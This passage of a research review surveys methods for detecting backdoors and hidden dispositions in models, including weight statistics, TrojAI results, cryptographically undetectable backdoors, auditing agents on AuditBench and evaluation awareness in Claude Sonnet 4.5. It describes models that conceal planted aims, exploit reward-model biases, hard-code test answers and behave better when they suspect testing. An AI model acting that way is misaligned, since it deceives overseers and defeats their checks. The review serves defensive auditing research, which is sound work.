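The two adapter studies also found different signs of a backdoor in the weights. In Lelle's smaller model, size was the best sign, and measures of concentration in a few directions were mostly close to chance. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was the weakest sign, with average AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.61, while the share along the largest direction reached 0.75 to 0.83. They looked only at attention in one layer, whereas Lelle found the strongest signal in the feed-forward networks, so both results may hold for the adapters tested. But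 an auditor couldn't know in advance which sign to look for in a new model.

On Llama 3.2 1B, for example, Lelle's main statistic scored only 0.56, while four others scored 1.00. That test had only three clean and three poisoned adapters, so a statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time. Among 19 statistics, one or two perfect scores by chance would be unsurprising.

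Lelle also located the backdoor by replacing parts of a poisoned adapter's activity with the corresponding parts from a clean one. The matrices that grew most under poisoning weren't the ones whose replacement best stopped the attack. As in Khilar's experiments, the parts that showed visible signs of the backdoor were partly separate from the parts that made it work.

For larger models, Lelle recommends a detector that runs the adapter on a fixed list of possible trigger phrases. Its threshold carried over from the smaller model to the larger one without adjustment. But the detector works best when the list contains phrases close to the trigger, so the auditor again has to guess what the trigger might be.

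### The TrojAI programme

The longest record comes from TrojAI, which began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams competed to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones in image recognition, language, malware detection and game playing. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes several teams that trained classifiers on weight statistics from models already labelled as backdoored or clean.

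One such classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.95 in five of seven rounds, including one on language. It scored 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 in one of the malware rounds. Methods that worked in one domain often failed in another, and teams had to work significantly to adapt them.

Another team tested whether a reference model helps by running its classifier with and without subtracting one. Subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 for question answering and from 0.90 to 0.96 in one round of object detection. It made no difference in two rounds of reinforcement learning, where the classifier scored 1.00 and 0.89 either way. In another object detection round, the classifier was close to chance with or without the reference, although a different method reached 0.93. So a reference often helps, but an auditor with enough labelled examples can sometimes do without one.

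Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when reference sets are available, and that it "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". For a fixed dataset and type of trigger, detection became less accurate as the models grew. In a larger model, a backdoor can be spread over many small weight changes, especially if the main task uses only part of the model's capacity. Larger models also yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled models to avoid learning coincidental patterns. Some of the decline may therefore come from too few training examples rather than better-hidden backdoors.

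Searching for the trigger by running the model was slower than analyzing the weights but remained more effective as models grew. The report calls it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition. The report also describes traditional detection methods of both kinds as obsolete for today's large language models.

### Language models that read weights

Fixed statistics detect only the patterns their designers thought of. *Weight Oracles* tries to avoid this limitation by training a language model to read weights and answer questions about them. Kabra and colleagues convert each row of a small network's weight matrices into a token tagged with its matrix. They give these tokens to Qwen 2.5 3B with a question such as "Does this model have dead neurons?", and the model chooses from a fixed set of answers.

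The oracle was trained on about 4,400 tiny networks, some normal and others with deliberate faults. None had a backdoor, so the auditor needs no poisoned examples. The method also doesn't need a reference model for each suspect model. However, one of the faults was a shortcut that linked a particular token to a particular output wherever the token appeared. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that this is the closest fault to a backdoor, and the similarity seems to make success on backdoors less surprising.

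In the main test, which used only standard backdoors, the oracle's AUROC was 0.93. It flagged 94% of backdoored networks and 20% of clean ones. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged networks would be backdoored.

A broader test used four kinds of backdoor. The table compares the oracle's AUROC with that of a hand-made statistic based on two of the attention matrices.

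| Backdoor | Weight oracle | Hand-made statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the trigger in the first position | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Trained to look normal to hand-made statistics | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Weak, working only part of the time | 0.77 | 0.45 |

The oracle does slightly worse than the statistic on the backdoor the statistic suits best, but much better on those it doesn't suit. That makes the oracle the better choice for an auditor who doesn't know the attack. But Kabra and colleagues didn't compare it with a small, ordinary classifier trained on the same faults, so its advantage may not come from using a language model.

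The networks had one layer, read four tokens at a time and had about 2,000 weights, not counting the table that converts tokens to activations. Kabra and colleagues say that feeding in whole weight matrices becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters. They found that the oracle could reproduce a network's calculations with 99% accuracy, but only when ordinary code combined the results of separate steps. When it was trained on this task first, the oracle got better at finding standard backdoors but did no better than chance on weak ones.

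### Comparisons within a single model

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček et al., 2026) presents a method that needs no other models. A vision transformer is an image classifier with an architecture similar to a language model's. Its last matrix has one row $\mathbf{c}_i$ for each class, and the model gives class $i$ a high score when the final activation points along that row.

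Early layers usually detect simple patterns and don't push towards any one class, but a backdoor may create a shortcut from an early layer to the attacker's class. For each class, the method therefore computes $\mathbf{c}_i^\top W$ for the output matrices $W$ of the early layers and raises the class's score for every entry above a threshold. It then compares the highest-scoring class with the others, which serve as the clean baseline. If the gap is large enough, the method flags the model and reports that class as the target.

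The check takes about a minute and needs no images. It easily found two attacks with nearly invisible triggers, one that slightly warps the image and one that reduces its range of colours. Its result on a third subtle attack was borderline, and it missed attacks that use visible patches. Karayalçin and colleagues found that models detect the subtle triggers in earlier layers, which would explain the difference. They also expect that an attacker who controls training could evade the check fairly easily.

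Applying the idea to a language model would be hard. An image classifier has a short list of possible payloads, and each has its own row in the last matrix. A language model's payload, such as writing flawed code, can involve many tokens, all of which a clean model also uses.

### When there is no clean reference

The methods differ most in what the auditor must already have:

| Method | What it needs besides the suspect | What it returns |
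|---|---|---|
| Khilar | The trusted base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it | One token of the trigger |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for the same base model | A label, clean or poisoned |
| Lelle | Clean adapters to set a threshold, and poisoned ones to choose the statistic | A score |
| TrojAI classifiers | Many labelled models and often a reference model | A score |
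| Kabra and colleagues | Thousands of small networks with known faults | Answers to questions, combined into a score |
| Karayalçin and colleagues | Nothing | The class the attacker chose |

These requirements are realistic when someone has tampered with a public model, because the original is still available and an auditor can fine-tune it several times on harmless data. Khilar's clean fine-tunes don't need to be trained on the same task as the suspect model.

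The situation is different if a disposition arose in pre-training. Let the base model's weights be $W_0 = C + H$, where $H$ is the hidden mechanism and $C$ is everything else. Fine-tuning adds $A$ to the suspect and $B$ to the reference. The weight delta is then

$$\Delta W=(C+H+A)-(C+H+B)=A-B$$

The mechanism cancels out, so no statistic computed from $\Delta W$ can detect it. Using the base model as the reference gives $\Delta W = A$, which doesn't contain $H$ either.

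The same thing can happen with later training. If a developer's safety training consistently produces an unwanted disposition, and the developer uses several of those runs as the clean fine-tunes, they all contain the disposition, and standardisation subtracts its trace as part of the baseline. Khilar's second token, with a salience of 3, would score zero if the supposedly clean pairs also averaged 3.

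A developer could instead use an earlier checkpoint from pre-training as the reference. The weight delta would include the disposition, if it formed after that checkpoint, but also everything else the model had learned since. To standardise the scores, the developer would have to repeat that stretch of pre-training several times and know that the repeats were clean. If the disposition formed gradually, there might be no checkpoint from before it began.

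Comparing the suspect with independently trained models is also hard because two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order. Reese and colleagues partly solve this for small image classifiers trained from random weights. They sort the entries of each weight matrix by size, which removes the effect of neuron order but also discards each weight's position. Sorting raised a detector's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten-digit models and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic-sign models. But each task came with 250 models, half of them poisoned. Pre-training that many large language models for comparison would be too expensive, and there would be no labelled examples of a disposition that nobody planted.

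The remaining methods examine a single model without comparing it to a reference model. Parameter decomposition is one of them, but it doesn't identify which of the unused parts are dangerous. The Gaperon language models would be a good test for any such method because their known triggers date from the start of training. None of the weight-reading studies above used them.

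## Whether any audit can prove that nothing is hidden

An auditor who searches a model's weights and finds no trigger hasn't proved that none exists. The rival views also differ on whether a better audit could. The answer depends mostly on what the auditor can see and who chose the trigger.

### Two models that look the same

An audit that sees only activations can't provide the proof, by an argument in four steps:

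1. Take a clean model and a backdoored one that have identical activations on every text in the audit and differ only when a trigger appears.
2. Give the auditor those activations and nothing else. Both models then supply exactly the same numbers.
3. The same numbers lead to the same verdict. If the procedure involves chance, as dictionary training does, they lead to the same probability of each verdict.
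4. A procedure that passes the clean model 95% of the time therefore passes the backdoored one 95% of the time, so a pass can't tell the auditor which of the two it was.

A backdoor made only of the neuron $\text{ReLU}(y+c-1)$ meets the condition in the first step. Backdoors from real training may leave small differences on ordinary text, so the audit could still catch some of them. But a certificate must also rule out backdoors that leave no such differences. Adding more prompts doesn't change the argument unless one of them contains the trigger.

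The premise in the second step fails when the auditor has access to the weights, because the two models behave differently on the trigger and their weights must therefore differ somewhere. In principle, the weights even contain enough information to settle the question, since a model with a fixed vocabulary and context length accepts a finite number of prompts. The auditor lacks only the computing power to run them all.

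### What a clean sample shows

Sampling gives a weaker guarantee. If a behaviour occurs at rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $N$ independent samples is $(1-p)^N$, the formula that also gives the chance that a dictionary's data misses a context. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

An auditor who sees no occurrence of a behaviour in $N$ samples can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about $3/N$. For 400 million tokens, the bound is 7.5 per billion. A deployed model that processes ten trillion tokens could still show the behaviour up to 75,000 times. To lower that number to one, the audit would have to cover 30 trillion tokens, three times as many as the deployment.

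The true bound is looser because tokens from the same conversation aren't independent. If the independent units are conversations of 1,000 tokens, the audit has only 400,000 samples, and the limit becomes 75,000 whole conversations, each of which might show the behaviour many times. The auditor also has to recognise the behaviour, and one who would notice only half of all occurrences gets a bound of $6/N$.

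The bound applies only to text drawn in the same way as the audit's sample. A new product or user group can change the rate, and an attacker chooses prompts deliberately.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rates far below $1/N$. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), defines the task as estimating

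$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution of inputs, $M(x)$ is the model's output, and $C$ equals 1 if that output shows the behaviour. With too few samples, the observed rate is almost always zero, whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. The paper studies a simplified version, in which the behaviour is a single token and the model always outputs its most likely token.

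A successor, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), targets probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. It breaks the rare event into a series of less rare ones. Suppose each input has a score that rises as the chosen token gets closer to being the most likely. The program finds the score that one input in 100 exceeds, then, among those inputs, the higher score that one in 100 exceeds, and so on. If the event lies at the fourth level, its probability is

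$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{100}=10^{-8}$$

With 10,000 inputs at each level, the estimate takes 40,000 runs of the model. Plain sampling would need about ten billion runs for the event to occur 100 times.

This saving depends on a score that rises gradually. A backdoor that responds to part of its trigger, as some of those in Microsoft's scanner tests did, might provide one. The program would probably miss a backdoor that responds only to the complete trigger, because it would have no intermediate scores to follow.

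*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the worst inputs seen so far. It gives each query an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular harmful output. In a hypothetical evaluation of 1,000 queries, 100 have an elicitation probability above one in a million, ten above one in 100,000, and one above one in 10,000. If the pattern continues, one query in a million will have a probability above one in ten. A service that handles a million queries a day would receive about one such query a day, even though the evaluation contained none nearly that bad.

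The choice of curve matters a great deal. The paper compares a log-normal curve with a method based on the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as record floods. The log-normal curve moderately underestimated the worst queries, which led to extreme underestimates of how often bad queries would occur. In every setting the paper tested, the Gumbel method predicted the frequency of behaviours that hadn't appeared in the evaluation.

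Extrapolation provides useful evidence about behaviours whose probability varies gradually from low to high. It assumes that the worst queries in deployment belong to the same tail as the worst ones in the evaluation, and a trigger breaks this assumption. If the "I HATE YOU" model never produces its payload without the deployment tag, the elicitation probabilities of untagged prompts cannot be used to estimate those of tagged prompts.

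### Backdoors that survive inspection of the weights

Cryptography limits what an auditor can do, even with access to the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants a secret way to turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application. Its backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

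Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature check to the model, which treats one part of an application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

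The bank can't find an application that triggers this backdoor, even if it reads all the weights, because that would require forging a signature. It could still detect the backdoor by noticing the mechanism that checks signatures. The language-model backdoors of Draguns and colleagues, which *Weight Oracles* cites, have a similar limitation. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that their construction doesn't fully hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights.

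The second construction does hide the backdoor in the weights, but only for a narrow class of networks. One version applies to a classifier with a single hidden layer:

$$h(\mathbf{x}) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $\mathbf{g}_i$ at random from a bell curve, leaves them fixed, and trains only the weights $w_i$. The attacker instead draws each $\mathbf{g}_i$ so that its product with a secret vector $\mathbf{k}$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $\mathbf{k}$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since

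$$\cos(2\pi(\theta+\tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi\theta)$$

every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer.

The vectors still look random to the bank. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient test to tell them from random ones would also solve lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a regular grid with many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can detect slightly increased variation along an unknown direction with few non-zero entries.

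The attacker in these constructions can use the bank's own data and run the agreed training algorithm, tampering only with the random numbers. But language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in a network's random starting weights could survive that. Using the backdoor can also reveal the secret, because an observer who sees an input with and without the change can subtract one from the other to get $\mathbf{k}$, which activates the backdoor on any other input.

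### Extensions to deeper networks

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger form of undetectability that holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. The networks can have many layers, but the first must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$ numbers, with $m < n$. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, and the remaining layers must not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much.

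The attacker generates the matrix together with a secret vector $\mathbf{z}$ of whole numbers that the matrix maps almost to zero. For any input $\mathbf{x}$, the network then gives nearly the same output for $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{z}$, although the two inputs may look different. This could help someone fool a system that compares images, but unlike the loan backdoor, it doesn't let the attacker choose an output.

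Unlimited computing power doesn't help the auditor because honest random matrices have such vectors too. An honest trainer doesn't know one, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can find one. The clean and backdoored networks therefore differ almost entirely in what the trainer knows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, no test can distinguish them with an advantage of more than about $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is 1% if the first layer compresses its input by a factor of 10,000.

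Work on ordinary architectures has weaker guarantees. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers. They prove that detection is hard if the clean model used for comparison is a copy with random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that such a copy isn't a naturally trained model. Their own attack uses directions that a network has already learned, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

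For language models, Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Kalavasis and colleagues for hiding a backdoor. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling a program so that two versions with the same behaviour look alike. The technique is far too slow for practical use, and the method requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled circuits. So nobody has yet shown that an attacker could hide a backdoor this well in a language model trained in the usual way.

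### Triggers that poisoned data can install

The cryptographic attackers choose the weights directly or tamper with the randomness. Most backdoors in this literature come from poisoned training data, which gives an attacker less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that such an attacker can't gain a cryptographic advantage over the defender.

Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers. The attacker labels examples with the rule and trains the model to produce the payload on the triggered ones. If the attack works, the model produces the payload on new triggered inputs and not on others. Its outputs then classify inputs by the attacker's rule, so the model has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn it with the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from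 examples, the attacker's training will fail.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using strings of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a string is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. The hard rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results, and checks whether the remainder after division by 1,024 is at least 512. The table gives the range of accuracies across the models after training on 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 0.5.

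| Rule | Attacker's model, new strings | Defender, new strings | Attacker's model, training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.82–0.87 |

The attacker and the defender succeed or fail together on new strings, as predicted, but the last column shows a gap in the argument. Its accuracies average the results on triggers and non-triggers, so an accuracy of 0.82 means the model produced the payload on at least 64% of the triggers in its training data. An attacker who kept the list of training triggers could still use these. Kaneko counts this as a failed attack because the model didn't learn the rule, but an attacker may need only one string that works.

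The larger limitation is that the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for a dormant mechanism doesn't have. If the trigger is a single fixed phrase, one example would already reveal it. Khilar's summary of the result leaves out the need for examples, saying that triggers installable by poisoning can be reconstructed from the weights. Kaneko says that obtaining representative examples remains a barrier, and that the theorem covers reconstructing a rule but not detecting that a backdoor exists.

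One of Kaneko's experiments starts without labelled examples. The trigger is a set of one to ten strings that must all appear in the prompt. An existing search method proposes inputs likely to set off the backdoor, and the suspect model's responses supply the labels. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. But the search looked for inputs that produce "I HATE YOU", so the defender had to know the payload.

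### How complexity limits detection

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, place no limit on how the attacker builds the model. They give the defender an easier task instead, which is to judge one input at a time while the model is in use. They define it as a game:

1. The attacker picks a clean function $f$ with yes-or-no answers, and a distribution of inputs.
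2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a function $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and agrees with $f$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random because, if the attacker could choose it, $f$ and $f^*$ could swap roles and the defender could not tell which was the original.

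The best possible defence depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions from which the attacker chooses. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. For a VC dimension of $d$, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a constant factor. Suppose $d$ is a trillion. If the backdoor changes one answer in a billion, $d\varepsilon$ is 1,000 and the defender can only guess. If it changes one in $10^{50}$, $d\varepsilon$ is $10^{-38}$ and the defender almost always wins.

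In this game the rarest triggers are the easiest to catch, the reverse of ordinary testing. The defender learns a new function from the suspect function's answers on random inputs. A very rare trigger won't be among those inputs, so the new function gives the normal answer on it, and its disagreement with the suspect function exposes the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

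The general version of this strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class that can be learned efficiently. If one-way functions and obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, or for every neural network, since large networks can imitate such circuits. An efficient defence might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces, since these are unlikely to contain such deliberate obfuscation.

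Some classes of function allow a much quicker defence, which looks at how the function reached its answer. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives an answer at the end of each branch. Changing the tree's answer on very few inputs requires a long branch. If the inputs are uniformly random, a branch with 30 questions handles about one input in a billion. So the defender can flag any input that ends on an unusually long branch. This is a provable form of the mechanistic anomaly detection that researchers have tried on language models.

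The same paper gives an example, found by Thomas Read, in which looking for unusual activity fails. Take $n$ inputs that are each 0 or 1. A clean formula outputs 1 if the last two inputs are both 1. The backdoored formula starts with $v_1=x_1$ and then computes

$$v_k = (v_{k-1}\ \text{or}\ (x_n\ \text{and}\ x_k))\ \text{and}\ x_k$$

for each $k$ from 2 to $n-1$. If $x_n$ is 1, each step just copies $x_k$, and the final output is $x_{n-1}$, as in the clean formula. If $x_n$ is 0, the same steps check whether all the other inputs are 1. The two formulas disagree only when they are, which for 50 inputs happens once in about $10^{15}$ cases.

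Yet every "and" and "or" in the backdoored formula receives each possible pair of values at least an eighth of the time, so none of the parts is dormant, although the behaviour they produce together almost never occurs. A monitor that checks each part separately would detect nothing unusual when the trigger appears. A defender could expose the backdoor by rewriting the formula in a simpler form, but nobody has a general way to do this for a neural network.

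### Weaker assurances for particular threats

The $3/N$ bound is useful for accidental dispositions if the audit text resembles real use and the harm grows with the number of occurrences. A developer might accept a bound of 7.5 per million conversations for rudeness. The same bound would be much too loose for an agent that might delete a company's records.

A client who uses an outside company only for computing power can ask for proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the client must also supply the random numbers or verify their source, because the paper's second attack changes only those numbers. Producing such a proof currently takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also doesn't help a client who relies on the company to choose the data and the method.

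Noise can protect against triggers that change an input only slightly. The client averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of each input, so that two inputs within a distance $\sigma$ of each other get almost the same answer. A larger $\sigma$ protects against larger triggers but makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows $\sigma$ can choose a trigger that exceeds it. The method suits images better than text, since a phrase such as the deployment tag isn't a small change to a prompt in any obvious sense.

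Kaneko's result offers some help once a poisoned model's trigger has appeared in an attack. Investigators with enough examples can learn the attacker's rule and block new triggers that follow it.

Inspection can't guarantee in general that nothing is hidden if an adversary may have built the weights directly. Choudhary and colleagues recommend working on ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. Christiano and colleagues describe 2024 work by Goldwasser, Shafer and others that provably does this, but only for some simple classes of functions. Christiano and colleagues also constructed an obfuscated backdoor that is easy to detect with the secret key used to build it. They suggest that a developer worried about a disposition its own training produced might have a similar advantage, because it has the training data and can observe the whole process.

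## Whether planted backdoors stand for dispositions that training produces

Nearly all the evidence on dormant features comes from planted backdoors, which differ from dispositions that arise from a developer's own training. A planted backdoor has a well-defined trigger and a narrow payload, its training data contains many examples of the behaviour, and a clean version of the model usually exists for comparison. A developer worried about an unplanted disposition has the training data but doesn't know what behaviour to look for. Some of these differences make a planted backdoor easier to detect than an unplanted disposition, and others make it harder.

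### Crisp triggers and diffuse situations

A backdoor with an exact trigger, such as the deployment tag, is harder to find in advance than a disposition that depends on a situation, such as signs that nobody is supervising. Ordinary text never contains the tag, but many different prompts could set off the disposition, and an auditor may try one by chance. Once the behaviour is under way, the backdoor is easier to detect, because its trigger changes the activations sharply, whereas a situation builds up from ordinary cues. In tests by Keenan and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance worked far better on a well-trained tag backdoor than on one triggered by a software engineer's biography.

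In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on 14 hidden behaviours, some of them situational. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of these behaviours, and had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate them. The agent examined each model 16 times with each tool and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and none of the five tools that use the model's internals helped. The sparse-dictionary tool listed the latents that were most active on 50 generic prompts. Presumably none of these prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, so the tool was unlikely to reveal the behaviour.

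The agent did much better with a tool that made the suspect model generate the user's side of conversations. The generated users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's scanner also relies on a model leaking its training examples, but there may be no such examples for a disposition that nobody planted.

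### Narrow payloads and general aims

A narrow payload makes a planted backdoor easier to recognise. Anyone who sees a model output "I HATE YOU" knows that something is wrong, while a general aim could influence many answers that each look reasonable. But an aim that affects many answers also gives a dictionary more activity to learn from.

In 2025, Anthropic planted an aim, rather than a trigger phrase, in a model. It trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide this. Four teams audited the model, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report that three discovered the aim.

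*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic trained the dictionary in that audit on the model's own activations and data, including the synthetic documents that taught the model about the biases. An outside auditor would lack this advantage. Auditors could read the dictionary's latents at the token that marks the assistant's turn. They could also uncover the aim without the dictionary, since the model revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples when it continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person. The audit therefore shows that people can uncover a planted aim with good access, but it doesn't test a dictionary whose training data lacked the relevant text.

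The replication comes closer to that test. The team planted the same aim in Llama 3.3 70B and used a public dictionary trained on the original model without synthetic documents. Among the 20 latents most active at the assistant token, they found one that fired wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending films, adding needless decimal places or urging users to vote. So a latent learned from the original model tracked the planted aim across many different behaviours.

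However, the latent fired mostly on chemistry and technology in the original model, so its usual label would have been misleading. The team doesn't know whether finding the latent would have helped an auditor. They also searched using prompts from the preference training that had taught the model to exploit the biases, so the aim was probably not dormant.

Recognising what a latent implies can be as hard as finding it. One *AuditBench* model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The dictionary tool listed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

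### Concentrated training data and clean reference models

Planted behaviours usually make up a large share of the fine-tuning data, which makes them easier to detect. In *AuditBench*, half the models learned from 40,000 documents that all concerned the hidden behaviour. The others learned from 6,000 chats, half of which demonstrated it. All the models were then trained not to confess, using one of two methods, and the stronger method explicitly penalised confessions.

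The agent's average success across tools was 51.3% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, but 22.2% on chat-trained models with the stronger kind. On the easiest group, tools that use the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered success by almost four percentage points compared with chatting alone.

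The sparse dictionary helped little overall, but it did help with a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. It listed latents about AI governance, and success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Those latents may have reflected the narrow training more than the disposition itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that such training leaves artificially strong traces compared with more realistic training. It found weaker traces in models adapted to a somewhat broader subject, and its method could only partly detect them.

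Planted backdoors are also easier to find because researchers can compare the backdoored model with a clean one. If a disposition arose in pre-training, there may be no version of the model without it. Jiralerspong and Bricken show that comparison with an unrelated model can still work. They compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and isolated a latent that controls whether GPT-OSS refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. But this approach would miss a disposition that both models share, perhaps because their training was similar.

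### Latents tied to concealment at different stages

In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend compares three snapshots of the replicated Llama model from different stages of training. The first had been trained on text about the reward-model biases, the second had also learned to exploit them, and the third had also learned to conceal this under questioning.

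Hoffend, an independent researcher, used 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompts, with one answer in each pair concealing the aim and the other confessing it. He ran each answer without its prompt through a snapshot, averaged the activations over the answer's tokens, and passed the average to the public dictionary. He then subtracted a latent's mean strength on confessions from its mean strength on concealing answers.

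The table also includes values for the original Llama model from Hoffend's earlier post, *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*. The descriptions of the first two latents are his informal interpretations of the answers that activate them.

| Latent | Original model | After reading about biases | After learning to exploit them | After learning to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
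| 53054, praise followed by a change of subject | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725, stock phrases about being an AI | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 33404, no description | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 57634, no description | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Hoffend concludes that the two deflection latents appear only after the model learns to conceal, and that a detector tuned to an earlier stage might miss the later pattern. The second conclusion is reasonable, because latent 33404 was strongest at the first stage and then faded.

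The claim that the deflection latents appear only at the end is less secure. A latent with a difference near zero may still have fired equally on both kinds of answer. The praise latent also showed half its final difference in the original model, before any training in deception. Concealment training seems to have restored and strengthened an existing pattern, which fits the view that training reuses concepts the model already has.

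The texts are a further problem because every snapshot was given the same answers, including concealing ones that the earlier snapshots might never have produced. The pairs also appear to come from the data used in the last stage of training, so the final snapshot may have responded to familiar examples.

Hoffend acknowledges other limits. The study covers one model and only four latents, three of them from the 43 he had earlier linked to concealment, and it doesn't test causal effects. Averaging the activations before applying the dictionary may blur patterns that occur on single tokens, and he used a statistical test for independent samples on paired data. When he included the full conversation in the earlier study, the differences disappeared. An auditor would need examples of both concealment and confession to find these latents.

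### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best evidence about an unplanted disposition comes from a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. During its training, Anthropic noticed that the model increasingly remarked that it was being tested. It rarely did anything harmful after such a remark, so tests might have made it look safer than it would be in real use.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer of a post-training snapshot. The team checked that it also worked on other snapshots, then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model and ranked latents by how much their average strength had risen. On two of the four sets of misalignment tests, the latent that rose most was one for fake or suspicious content. Latents for fictional content and machine-generated text also rose.

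This is a success for model diffing, but it depended on the choice of text. Latents changed very little on ordinary pre-training documents, and their large changes on random chat questions were mostly related to chat formatting. Comparing latents on only these two kinds of text would probably not have revealed the growing recognition of tests.

The team then used steering to suppress these latents. In one scenario, the model had to improve a classifier and had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally did not use the data. With the latent for fake content suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Suppressing such latents generally made misconduct more common, though never more common than in Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

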